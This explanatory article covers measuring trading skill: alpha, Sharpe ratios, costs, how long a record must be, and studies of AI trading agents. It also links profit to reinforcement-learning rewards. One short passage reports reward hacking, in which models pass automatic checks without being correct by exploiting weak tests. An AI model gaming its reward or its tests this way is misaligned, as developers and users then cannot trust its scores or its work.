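# Markets, profit and backtests as tests of trading and business skill

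## What a monetary score is and why it is used to test skill

A monetary score is a figure for money made or lost that people use to judge the skill of someone or something, such as a trader, a fund manager, a chief executive or an AI system. Examples include a fund's yearly return, a company's profit, and the gain a trading rule would have made on old prices. Investors and company boards have long relied on such figures. AI developers have a newer reason to care about them, which comes from how they train their models.

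Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that received more reward. The reward is a number that the developer has chosen to increase. For example, if a model writes one right and one wrong solution to an algebra problem, the right one gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0, and the procedure makes the model slightly more likely to write solutions like the right one. A program assigns these rewards by comparing each answer with the known one. Such a program is a verifier, a procedure that scores an outcome without a person judging the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic checkers and proof assistants as verifiers for mathematics, unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and check its output) for software, database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for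 games.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list profit, sales, stocks and income among grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment rather than from a person's judgment of an action before its consequences are known. They argue that an expert who rates proposals cannot reward a strategy whose merit the expert fails to see, so the rater's understanding limits what the learner can learn. A market doesn't have this limit, because a strategy that works makes money even if every expert thinks it is foolish. This is an advantage over human raters, but it leaves open what the money is evidence of.

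### One trader, one year

A hypothetical trader starts January with $1 million and ends December with $1.2 million, without adding or withdrawing any money. Her return, the gain divided by the starting sum, is 20 percent. An index of the shares in her market returned 17 percent over the same year.

The index is her benchmark, meaning the return an investor could have had without the skill under test. She beat it by 3 percentage points, which is $30,000 on her capital. An investor with the same capital who bought an index-tracking fund in January and held it would have made the other $170,000.

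She may have made the $30,000 without any talent for picking shares. Exposure is the part of a portfolio's movement that the market, or a known style of investing, explains. Exposure to the market is called beta, and a portfolio with a beta of 2 tends to rise and fall twice as much as the market. Econlib's *William F. Sharpe*, a biography of the economist, gives an example in which a riskless investment pays 5 percent and the market's expected return is 8 percent, an excess return of 3 percentage points. A portfolio with a beta of 2 should then earn 6 points above the riskless rate, or 11 percent in all. An investor can get that expected return by borrowing money to buy more of the index.

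Now suppose that the riskless rate in the trader's year was also 5 percent, so that the index made 12 points above it, and suppose her beta was 1.25. The return that her exposure alone would explain is

5 + 1.25 × (17 − 5) = 20 percent.

That accounts for her entire 20 percent return, taken here as a figure after costs. Her alpha, the return left after subtracting costs and the part explained by her exposures, is therefore zero. With a beta of 1, her alpha would be 3 points. With a beta of 0.8, the explained return would fall to 14.6 percent and her alpha would be 5.4 points, so she would have done better than a plain comparison with the index suggests. She has the same $200,000 in her account in all three cases.

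The Sharpe ratio accounts for risk more generally. O’Connor, in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, defines it as the average return in excess of cash divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. The standard deviation, which traders call volatility, measures how widely returns scatter around their average. If the trader's volatility was 20 percent a year, her ratio is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. If the index had a volatility of 16 percent, its ratio is 12 divided by 16, which is also 0.75. The ratios are equal because her figures match those of somebody who borrows to hold 1.25 times the index, which multiplies the excess return and the volatility by the same factor. If she had made her 20 percent with a volatility of 12 percent, her ratio would be 1.25, and borrowing to hold more of the index could not explain the difference.

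People usually quote the ratio per year, even when they compute it from monthly returns. They multiply the monthly average by 12 and the monthly standard deviation by the square root of 12, ignoring compounding. An average of 1.25 percent a month above cash, with a monthly standard deviation of about 5.8 percent, gives the trader's 15 and 20 percent a year.

A real record takes years to build, so traders also rely on backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have done on past data. For example, a trader's rule might be to buy, each month, the twenty shares that rose most in the month before. A program can apply the rule to prices from 2006 to 2020 and add up the gains. If she tries forty versions of the rule on those prices and keeps the best, the prices are in-sample, meaning she used them to choose the rule. Prices from 2021 to 2025, which she kept apart from the choice, are out-of-sample.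 If the winning version makes 24 percent a year in-sample and 9 percent out-of-sample, the 9 percent is the better guide to future returns, because she picked the rule for how well it suited the earlier years.

Even a careful backtest is a different kind of result from money in an account. Thompson Hine's *hypothetically speaking advertising your back tested performance*, a law firm's note for investment advisers, warns that hypothetical performance has the benefit of hindsight and involves no real market risk. Nobody had to decide during the bad months whether to continue. The note adds that the figures may rest on assumptions that do not match the strategy on offer.

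### Three claims that one figure may support

"She made 20 percent when the index made 17" can stand behind three different claims:

- She made money.
- Her decisions were better than the alternatives open to her.
- She will do it again.

The account shows only that she made money, and only if it values her unsold holdings at prices a buyer would pay. It doesn't show whether her decisions were good, because a bad decision can make money. Suppose the extra $30,000 came from a single bet with an even chance of winning $30,000 or losing $50,000. That bet loses $10,000 on average, but her December statement would look the same as if she had found a bargain.

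Before anyone can conclude that she decided well, they need to know:

- what the 20 percent leaves out, such as trading costs, fees and interest on borrowed money;
- what else she could have bought. If her job was to invest in small technology companies, and those rose 25 percent, then the index was the wrong comparison and she finished 5 points behind;
- her exposures, for the reason already given;
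- how much she could have lost. A portfolio with one chance in ten of losing half its value also makes 20 percent in a year when the chance does not come up;
- what she knew, or could have known, when she made each trade.

The claim that she will do it again needs further facts:

- how many separate decisions produced the 3 points. One takeover bid for one company she happened to hold is weaker evidence than two hundred small positions that came out slightly ahead;
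- how many years the record covers, since luck averages out slowly;
- how many other traders were in the running. An investor who named her in January has learned more from her year than one who picked her in December as the best of five hundred;
- whether the conditions that favoured her will last, and whether competitors have noticed what she was doing;
- whether the method still works with $1 billion in place of $1 million;
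- whether next year's trader is the same one. A manager may lose the analyst who had the ideas, and a developer may update an AI model under an unchanged name.

A trader who made good decisions may still fail to repeat her result, because other traders may have since removed the real mispricing she found. She may also repeat it without making good decisions. If her portfolio has a beta of 1.25 and no other difference from the index, she will beat the index in every year when it returns more than the riskless rate, and a run of such years can look like talent.

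### A checked answer and a noisy payoff

The main difference between profit and the scores developers use to train models in mathematics and code is that profit depends on when the work is done. A proof checker gives the same result for a proof today and next year, but a trader who repeats this year's trades next year, for the same reasons, will get a different score, possibly with the opposite sign.

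It changes the statistical problem too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats the training of language models as a matter of statistics, describes the verifier's score in mathematics and coding as usually 0 or 1 and deterministic, or nearly so. The hard part there is to find the rare right answers among a huge number of possible ones. When people rate the answers instead, the hard part is to estimate a hidden quality from noisy opinions. Profit removes the opinions and brings the estimation problem back, because the quality of the decision is hidden again, this time behind a noisy payoff. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, call market rewards "verifiable but inherently noisy" and write the return as a sum,

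r = r* + ξ,

where r* is the part that the reasoning behind the decision justifies and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is market noise with an average of zero. For the trader's lead over the index, r is 3. That fits an r* of 1 with 2 points of good luck. It fits an r* of −2 with 5 points of good luck equally well, and also an r* of 6 in a year when luck cost her 3. One equation cannot fix two unknowns, however exactly the broker reports the left-hand side.

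Profit has some properties of a good verifier but lacks others. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and it breaks verifiability into five properties. The first is a continuous reward, which makes it easy to rank many solutions. Profit does better on this than mathematics, where most answers are simply right or wrong. The second is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Everyone can agree on the trader's $200,000 and still disagree about her decisions, because so much about her remains to be found out. The third is speed. Wei wants checks that take seconds, but a live trade takes as long as the trader holds it. The fourth is the ability to check many solutions at once. A backtest does this easily, but a live test needs capital for every strategy,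 and because all the strategies trade through the same year, a hundred of them do not amount to a hundred independent trials. Profit does worst on the fifth property, low noise, which means a tight link between the score and the quality of the solution.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), writes that for an AI to practise a task, the environment has to be resettable, efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable. A year of trading is rewardable, but nobody can rerun it to see how a different choice would have turned out. A backtest can be reset and rerun, but it replays a single history, and the developer may already know how that history ended.

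*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one failure mode of automatic checking, in which a model finds solutions that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests. Profit can fail as a test in the same way. A poor decision can also make real money, even when the check works perfectly.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops measuring what people chose it for once they use it as a target. Suppose the trader's employer promises her a bonus for beating the index by 3 points. Before the promise, a 3-point lead was at least some evidence of good stock picking. Now she has a reason to borrow $250,000 at 5 percent and put the whole $1.25 million into the index. This plan makes exactly 20 percent on the original $1 million if the index rises 17 percent, but loses 22.5 percent if the index falls by the same amount. AI developers call it reward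 hacking when training raises a system's reward without producing what they wanted the reward to measure.

### Who uses these scores, and for what

Investors use monetary scores to choose managers. O'Connor calls the Sharpe ratio a popular device for rating portfolios and the people who run them. In the United States, advisers who advertise their performance must give one-, five- and ten-year figures. Under staff guidance in *Marketing Compliance*, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, they may use slightly older figures until the year-end ones are ready. An investor who hires a trader will receive her future returns, so the claim that matters to the investor is that she will repeat her past result. Of the claims made from a single year's result, this one has the least support.

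Boards use company results to set executive pay, and US rules require companies to disclose both in a "pay versus performance" table. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the table covers up to five years and shows executives' pay alongside the company's total shareholder return, the return of a peer group, net income and a measure that the company chooses. The peer group is a benchmark for the company, as the index is for the trader. A board that pays for the year just ended mainly needs to know whether the executive's decisions were good, which is hard to judge when thousands of other people also worked on the result. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules*, the SEC proposed on 13 November 2026 to limit the disclosure to cumulative shareholder return over three years. The current rules apply until the SEC adopts new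 ones.

Researchers use returns to compare AI agents that take in market information and issue orders on their own. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies. Eighty of them described a system that outputs tradable actions, such as orders or portfolio allocations, and tested those actions in a backtest, a simulation or live trading. A ranking of such agents is a claim about how good their decisions are, and a reader who picks the top one for real use also assumes that the ranking will hold in other months.

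Developers use returns as a reward in training, as Sun and colleagues do with the ten-day return above an index of Chinese shares. These developers have the most urgent need to know whether each decision was good, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever decisions came before a reward. An investor who mistakes luck for skill hires one wrong manager, but a training run can reward luck thousands of times and build each mistake into the model.

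## Choosing the score: costs, risk and the benchmark

A developer training on returns, or an investor comparing managers, first has to decide whether to measure returns before or after costs, as a percentage or a sum of money, and with or without an adjustment for risk. They also have to choose a benchmark. Each choice can change who ranks first.

### Before or after costs

The net return is the gross return minus costs, and it is what investors end up with. The gross return helps answer the narrower question of whether a trader can find mispriced shares at all. A trader who finds them may still lose money because trading too often runs up costs.

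Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten AI models as traders of Chinese shares. They charged 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on each purchase and 15 on each sale, which averages 10 if an agent buys about as much as it sells. On that assumption, the agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which traded about 101 times the value of its portfolio per year, paid roughly 10 percent of the portfolio in fees every year. Doubao-Seed-2.0 traded 14 times its portfolio and paid about 1.4 percent.

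Even a correct forecast can earn nothing after trading costs. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had the model GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of company headlines, and the ratings had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns. But trading on them would have meant replacing 82 percent of the top-rated shares each day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have erased the gap in returns between the best- and worst-rated groups.

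Costs also rise with the size of an order, because a large buyer pushes up the price she pays. In Wang's simulations each trade costs 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, plus an impact charge of

daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily trading volume).

Suppose a trader expects to gain 15 basis points by buying a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent and a trading volume of $1 billion a day. Price impact depends on the size of her order, and her other costs are 5 basis points. This example ignores the overnight gap and the cost of selling later. On an order of $100,000, impact costs 2 basis points, so she keeps 8, or $80. On an order of $1.1 million, impact costs about 6.6 basis points, so she keeps 3.4, or about $370. At $2.5 million she keeps nothing. Her percentage return is highest when she trades least, but she makes the most money with an order of about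 $1.1 million.

### Percentage or money

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) argue in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry* that money is the better measure of skill. The Investment Adviser Association's *Research Spotlight* (2019) gives their formula for the value a fund adds: its gross abnormal return (its return before fees minus its benchmark's return) multiplied by the assets it manages.

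Alpha and dollar value added can rank managers in opposite orders. Suppose Ana runs $100 million and beats her benchmark by 4 percent a year before fees, while Ben runs $2 billion and beats his by 1 percent. Ana has the higher alpha, but she adds $4 million a year while Ben adds $20 million.

Ben's past strengthens the case for scoring managers by the money they add. Suppose he once ran $200 million and beat his benchmark by 5 percent, which added $10 million. Investors then sent him more money than his best ideas could absorb. His alpha fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, while the money he added doubled to $20 million. The lower alpha doesn't mean he became worse at his job. If he charges a 1 percent fee, his investors now only match the benchmark. His alpha after fees is zero, as it would be for a free index fund run by someone with no skill.

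Berk and van Binsbergen studied over 6,000 actively managed equity funds from January 1975 to March 2011. They found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and that large differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years. Investors gave more capital to the better funds. Differences in skill therefore appear mainly in fund size rather than in gross alpha, as Berk and van Binsbergen wrote in a 2014 working paper of the same title. A few giant funds could make the average positive by themselves, but Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras (2022), in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that most funds added value. They also found that the best ideas are hard to scale up, as in Ben's case.

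Measuring performance in money magnifies luck as well as skill. A $50 billion fund that beats its benchmark by a lucky 0.2 percentage points appears to have added $100 million. The ten-year persistence suggests that luck does not explain everything, although it doesn't rule out luck for any one fund. The measure is also a poor guide for someone with $10,000 to invest, who will earn the fund's percentage return after fees.

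For AI agents, it often makes no difference whether the score is in percentages or dollars. If every agent starts with the same capital, converting percentages to dollars multiplies all the scores by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. The dollar score adds information only if someone tests the agents with different amounts of capital, or if investors have decided how much to give each one.

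### Raw or risk-adjusted

Alpha and value added both depend on knowing what return would have been normal. The usual method is a factor regression. A factor is the return of a simple portfolio that stands for the market or for a style of investing. For each day or month, the regression sets

excess return = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + error,

where each F is a factor's return in that period and each β is the portfolio's exposure to that factor. The procedure picks the α and the βs that make the squared errors as small as possible over the whole record. An exposure of 0.3 to growth shares means that the portfolio tends to gain an extra 0.3 percent when growth shares beat the index by 1 percent, if the other factors stay still.

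Wang uses four factors. The market factor is the return of an S&P 500 fund minus that of Treasury bills. Size is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund, and growth is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of the S&P 500 fund. Momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. A hypothetical portfolio that made 12 percent after costs in a year when Treasury bills paid 4 percent had an excess return of 8 points.

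| Factor | Factor's return (points) | Exposure | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Size | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Growth | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Momentum | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All four | | | 7.8 |

The manager's alpha is 8 − 7.8, or 0.2 points. She can truthfully advertise a lead of 3 points over the index, which returned 9 percent that year. Subtracting only the market's contribution would leave 2.5 points. Including the other three styles in the regression removes nearly all of her lead, and an investor could have bought those styles without her.

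### What AI traders earned

Wang applied this regression to AI agents in a benchmark called rta-bench-1. (In AI research, a benchmark is a standard test, not the return a manager has to beat.) It covers three periods in the US stock market: the 2026 rally up to 11 November, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, a model received prices, indicators and news for 56 large companies and replied with orders. It started with $100,000, could hold at most ten stocks, and could not bet on falling prices. Wang showed the models each headline only after its publication time, and hid names and dates in 48 of the 91 runs to limit how much the models could rely on memory.

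The table gives returns in percent, with the range of the six models' average returns in the runs with hidden names.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Six models | Trend-following rule | All 56 stocks, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1 | −0.6 to +8.1 | +19.0 | +11.4 |
| 2022 | −18.6 | −8.4 to +1.4 | −5.9 | −12.4 |
| 2020 | +17.2 | +0.9 to +25.4 | +67.4 | +40.1 |

In 2022 every model beat the index fund by at least 10 points in raw returns, but the agents kept an average of only 44 percent of their money in stocks that year, and the rest earned interest. In 2020 Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 25.4 percent and beat the fund by 8 points, which Wang attributes to its tilt towards growth stocks. Its alpha was 3.6 percent a year, with a t-statistic of only 0.4.

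No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. This is only weak evidence that the models lacked skill, because the median standard error of a run's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so a typical run needed an alpha of about 14 percent a year to be significant. The average alpha over all the runs is a stricter test. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1, so the group as a whole is unlikely to have had skill, though one model in it might have.

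Exposures made up 78 percent of the return in the median run. Wang computes this share from the absolute sizes of the parts, so losses count the same as gains. For instance, if exposure to the market adds 7 points and alpha takes away 2, the share is 7 out of 9, or 78 percent. The remaining 22 percent is a loss in this example, so it can't be read as a measure of skill.

Wang also compared the agents' choices with random ones, a test that doesn't require a factor model. He replaced the stock in each buy or sell order with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Of the 91 runs, 7 were in the top 5 percent and 6 in the bottom 5 percent; chance alone would put four or five in each. The stocks that the agents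 sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32 percent over the next five trading days.

The return from a single run was too noisy to rank the models. When two runs of the same model over the same period differed only in the random seed, a number that sets details such as the made-up company names, their returns were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna made 1.5 percent in 2026, but 16.1 percent when Wang reran it with the same seed on a slightly different version of the code.

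These results cover only agents that traded without tools or long-term memory, using models that ranged from a small open one with 3 billion parameters to mid-size commercial ones. The stocks are today's largest US companies, which is why holding all of them did so well in 2020. The results may not carry over to small companies, where prices adjust to news more slowly. Three of the six models had only one seed per period. Wang is the sole author and wrote the software, but he has published it so that others can check the scores.

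Zhu and colleagues tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a benchmark called KTD-Fin. The agents traded the shares of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026, and saw neither company names nor dates. The method of finding alpha is different too. For each day, Zhu and colleagues run a regression across all the shares,

return of share i = common part + Σ (style of share i × that day's payoff to the style) + remainder of share i.

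They use nine styles, including momentum, volatility and liquidity, and measure them before the day begins. The agent's alpha for the day is the sum of the remainders of its shares, weighted by how much of each it held. Four of the ten agents show what the split can reveal, in percentage points over the whole period:

| Agent | Common part | Styles | Alpha | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
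| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

The index returned 36.9 percent. Five of the ten agents beat it by median return over repeated runs, which is how the leaderboard ranks them. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had an alpha above zero. GPT-5.5 came second on the leaderboard but sixth by alpha. The four agents with the worst alphas also traded the most. Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for the alphas, so readers cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4.7 really picked shares better than Qwen3.6-Plus. The gap between either of them and Kimi-K2.6 is harder to attribute to chance.

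Both studies found that exposures explain most of what the agents earned, but they define alpha differently. The regression in KTD-Fin has no term for industries, so it would count a successful bet on semiconductor companies as skill in picking shares. Wang's regression has no volatility factor, so it may count a gain as alpha that Zhu and colleagues would assign to style.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

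Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls the underlying difficulty the joint-hypothesis problem. In *My Life in Finance*, he explains that nobody can test whether markets are efficient (whether prices fully reflect the available information) without a model of the returns investors require. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a researcher who assumes that a share's expected return depends only on its beta. If the data contradict the prediction, the market may be inefficient, the model may be wrong, or both.

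A test of a manager's skill has the same problem. A positive alpha may mean that she found mispriced shares, or that she was paid for taking a risk that the regression leaves out. A longer record makes the estimate of alpha more precise, but it doesn't show which factors belong in the regression. Researchers can't settle on the right model first and then test managers, because almost all such models assume that markets are efficient, as Fama also points out.

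Value shares, whose prices are low relative to the company's book value, are a long-running example. Fama and Kenneth French added value and company size to the market factor, and read the higher returns of value shares as a reward for risk. Econlib notes that this reading assumes efficient prices, and cites Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny among those with evidence that investors misprice these shares. A manager who bought them may therefore have taken a risk that others avoided, or profited from other people's mistakes. Either way, her alpha is near zero in a regression that includes a value factor.

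### Buffett's record

The dispute matters most for investors with outstanding records. *Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) studied Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79 and a significant alpha against the traditional factors. The alpha was no longer significant when the regression also included two other factors, "betting against beta" and "quality minus junk". "Betting against beta" is the return of low-beta shares minus that of high-beta shares, after scaling both groups to the same beta. "Quality minus junk" is the return of companies with strong, stable businesses minus that of weak ones.

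Frazzini and colleagues also estimate that Buffett's leverage averaged about 1.7 to 1, meaning $1.70 of investments for each dollar of capital. Leverage can explain high returns, but it doesn't raise the Sharpe ratio, just as borrowing to hold more of an index doesn't. His high ratio must therefore come from what he bought. They conclude that his returns came from using leverage to hold cheap, safe, high-quality stocks, not from luck or magic.

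That conclusion can support the view that his record comes from exposure. A program could follow such a recipe today, and the regression shows no reliable sign of anything beyond it. He may still have some skill in picking individual companies, because a statistically insignificant alpha doesn't prove that the true alpha is zero.

The argument for skill is that Buffett took control of Berkshire in 1965, decades before researchers published these two factors in the 2010s. In 1980 an investor could not match the return on quality minus junk without skill, because no fund offered it. Anyone who wanted that return had to work out which companies to buy and how much to borrow, and then stay with the plan through bad years. Researchers also chose the factors after seeing decades of returns, and including them in a regression removes any credit to Buffett for having found the same pattern earlier.

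Part of the pattern came from Buffett's teacher, Benjamin Graham, who had been recommending cheap, safe companies in print since the 1930s. It still seems fair to credit Buffett with skill for acting on it so early and on such a scale, even if his alpha against today's factors is zero. But an investor choosing a manager today can buy exposure to low-risk and high-quality shares through funds, so a manager who offers only that is worth no more than those funds charge.

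## How long a record must be to tell skill from luck

Luck will give a trader who can beat her benchmark some losing years, and one who can't some winning years. Its effect averages out as a record gets longer, but slowly. How long a record must be to tell the two traders apart depends on the size of a trader's average gain relative to how much her gains usually vary, which the Sharpe ratio measures.

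### From a ratio to a number of years

Suppose a strategy earns an average of 5 percent a year above cash with a volatility of 10 percent, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. One year's result typically misses the true average by about 10 points. If the years are independent, the average over T years misses it by about 10/√T points, which is the standard error. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

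t = 5 ÷ (10/√T) = 0.5 × √T.

For any strategy, t is about the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The usual bar is 1.96. A strategy with a true average of zero gets that far from zero, in one direction or the other, once in twenty tests. Setting t to 1.96 and solving for the years gives

years needed = (1.96 ÷ Sharpe ratio)².

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 1.96 | Years for an 80 percent chance of passing |
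|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The records in the last column are longer because a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has an expected t of 1.96 after 15 years, so it fails the test about half the time. To pass four times out of five, it needs an expected t of 2.80, because t falls more than 0.84 below its expected value in only a fifth of cases. That takes (2.80 ÷ 0.5)², or 31 years.

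Using monthly instead of yearly returns doesn't shorten the record needed. There are twelve times as many observations, but the monthly ratio is smaller than the yearly one by a factor of the square root of 12, and the two effects cancel.

*What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) uses the same rule and estimates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs a record of roughly eleven years. The paper also reports results for the nine years from 2017 to 2025. A strategy that held assets only while their prices were trending upwards made 55 percent on a set of 39 exchange-traded funds. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights made 23 percent with a ratio of 0.55. Both fell short of the required t-statistic of about 2, but an S&P 500 fund with a ratio of 0.85 passed.

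The index fund passed this test because the test only measures whether a strategy beat cash. To test a manager's skill, an investor divides the manager's alpha by the volatility of the returns that the manager's exposures don't explain. The result is the information ratio, and the table works for it too. A manager with an alpha of 2 percent a year and unexplained volatility of 6 percent has a ratio of 0.33 and needs a record of about 35 years, which is most of a career.

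### Errors, fat tails and related months

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far an estimated ratio may lie from the true one. If returns are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the standard error is

√((1 + S²/2) ÷ n),

where n is the number of returns and S is the ratio per period, so a monthly ratio for monthly returns. After 15 years of monthly returns, an estimated yearly ratio of 0.5 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.01 to 1.01. The record fits a strategy that earns nothing above cash, and also one twice as good as it looks. Many reports leave the error out altogether. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, put this first in their list of five common pitfalls.

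Lo also warns against routinely multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to get a yearly one. A fund with rarely traded assets may revalue them gradually, so its good and bad months tend to come in runs. This makes yearly volatility higher than the monthly figure suggests. If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring months, 0.09 between months two apart, and so on, a yearly ratio quoted as 1 is really about 0.75. The record needed to tell skill from luck then rises from 4 years to about 7.

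Large losses make the estimate worse. Lopez de Prado (2017) gives an extension by Mertens that replaces the top of Lo's fraction with

1 + S²/2 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 3)/4 × S².

Skewness is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, monthly skewness of −2 and kurtosis of 13, the 95 percent interval for its ratio excludes zero after about 7 years, compared with about 4 years for a strategy with the same ratio and bell-shaped returns.

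This correction works only if the record includes the bad months. A strategy that gains half a percent above cash in 99 months out of 100, and loses half its value in the other, earns about the same as cash on average. It has a 55 percent chance of going five years without the loss, and its measured Sharpe ratio is very high until the loss happens.

### Counting bets in place of years

Some traders can prove themselves much sooner because they make more decisions. Richard Grinold, a researcher in quantitative investing, set out the relationship in 1989:

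information ratio = correlation of forecasts with outcomes × √(independent bets per year).

A correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and outcomes means being right 52.5 percent of the time on bets that win or lose equal amounts. A manager with this skill who makes 12 such bets a year has an information ratio of 0.17 and needs 128 years to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. One who makes 400 has a ratio of 1 and needs 4 years. Each needs about 1,540 bets, so a longer record helps only because it contains more bets. A chief executive with the same skill, who makes a handful of large decisions a year, would need a longer record than either manager.

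The bets have to be independent, and this is easy to get wrong. Four hundred purchases of oil companies are mostly one bet on the price of oil. If every pair of the 400 bets has payoffs with a correlation of even 0.02, together they provide only as much evidence as about 45 independent bets, and the record needed to tell skill from luck grows from 4 years to more than 34.

High-frequency market makers are at the other extreme. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the small difference many times over. According to Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), filed before it went public, the company had one losing day in 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and February 2014. Yet about 49.6 percent of its trades in early 2014 did not make a profit. It made around 3.2 million trades a day, so a tiny average gain per trade was enough to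 make almost every day profitable.

The chart of daily income in the filing implies an average of about $1.5 million and a standard deviation of about $0.5 million. The ratio of the two is about 3 per day, or nearly 50 per year. If the trades had all been independent and equal in size, a gap of 0.8 percentage points between the share of winning trades and the share of all others would have given a ratio of about 14 per day, so the real trades must have overlapped or differed in size. Even so, the evidence against luck is overwhelming. A firm with an even chance of winning or losing each day would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 days in a row, so a month of results would have made luck an unlikely explanation. A few more months would have tested the firm in different market conditions.

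Virtu's daily figure is trading income before most of the cost of running the company. In 2013 this income was $414.5 million and net income was $182.2 million. Virtu also says it avoids betting on the direction of prices, so its record is good evidence of skill in market making, which depends on technology, low costs and hedging, but little evidence about whether anyone there could pick shares.

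### A thousand managers without skill

So far the investor has chosen a manager before seeing that manager's results. Now suppose that 1,024 managers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the index in any year. About 512 beat it in the first year, and about 256 of those beat it again in the second. After ten years, one manager is expected to have beaten it every year, and the chance that at least one has is 63 percent.

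Ten wins in a row would be strong evidence of skill if the manager had been named in advance, because the probability of such a run by luck is 1 in 1,024. But if she was picked from 1,024 managers because of her run, chance alone would be expected to produce one like it. A t-statistic of 1.96 has the same weakness, since about 26 of the 1,024 managers would exceed it by luck. The best of many backtests is misleading for the same reason.

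But an investor can compare many managers' records to learn how much skill exists in the group, without learning who has it. Cochrane explains in his teaching notes that luck alone should spread the managers' average returns by a predictable amount, so any additional spread must come from differences in skill.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, applied this idea to 3,156 actively managed US equity funds from January 1984 to September 2006. Their procedure was as follows:

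- They ran a factor regression for each fund to estimate its alpha.
- They subtracted that alpha from the fund's monthly returns. This left its volatility and exposures in place but made its true alpha zero.
- They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats. They used the same months for every fund, because funds tend to do well or badly together.
- They estimated every fund's alpha again from the drawn months, and repeated the whole exercise 10,000 times.

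The table compares the funds' actual t-statistics with those expected from simulations in which no fund has skill, using the market, company size and value as factors. "After costs" means the returns investors received, while "before costs" adds back the funds' stated expenses but not their trading costs.

| Percentile of funds | Simulated t, true alpha zero | Actual t after costs | Actual t before costs |
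|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, even the fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than the fund at the same percentile in a simulation where every fund just covers its costs. About 30 percent of the real funds had a positive alpha after costs, and Fama and French conclude that most of these were lucky. Before costs, the real funds' results were more extreme at both ends than the simulated ones, which suggests that some managers were better than the benchmark and some worse.

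To measure the difference, Fama and French added made-up skill to the simulations until the results resembled the real ones. The fit was best when true alpha, before costs, had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year. About a sixth of managers would then have a true alpha above 1.25 percent. But the average standard error of a single fund's estimated alpha was 3.4 percent a year.

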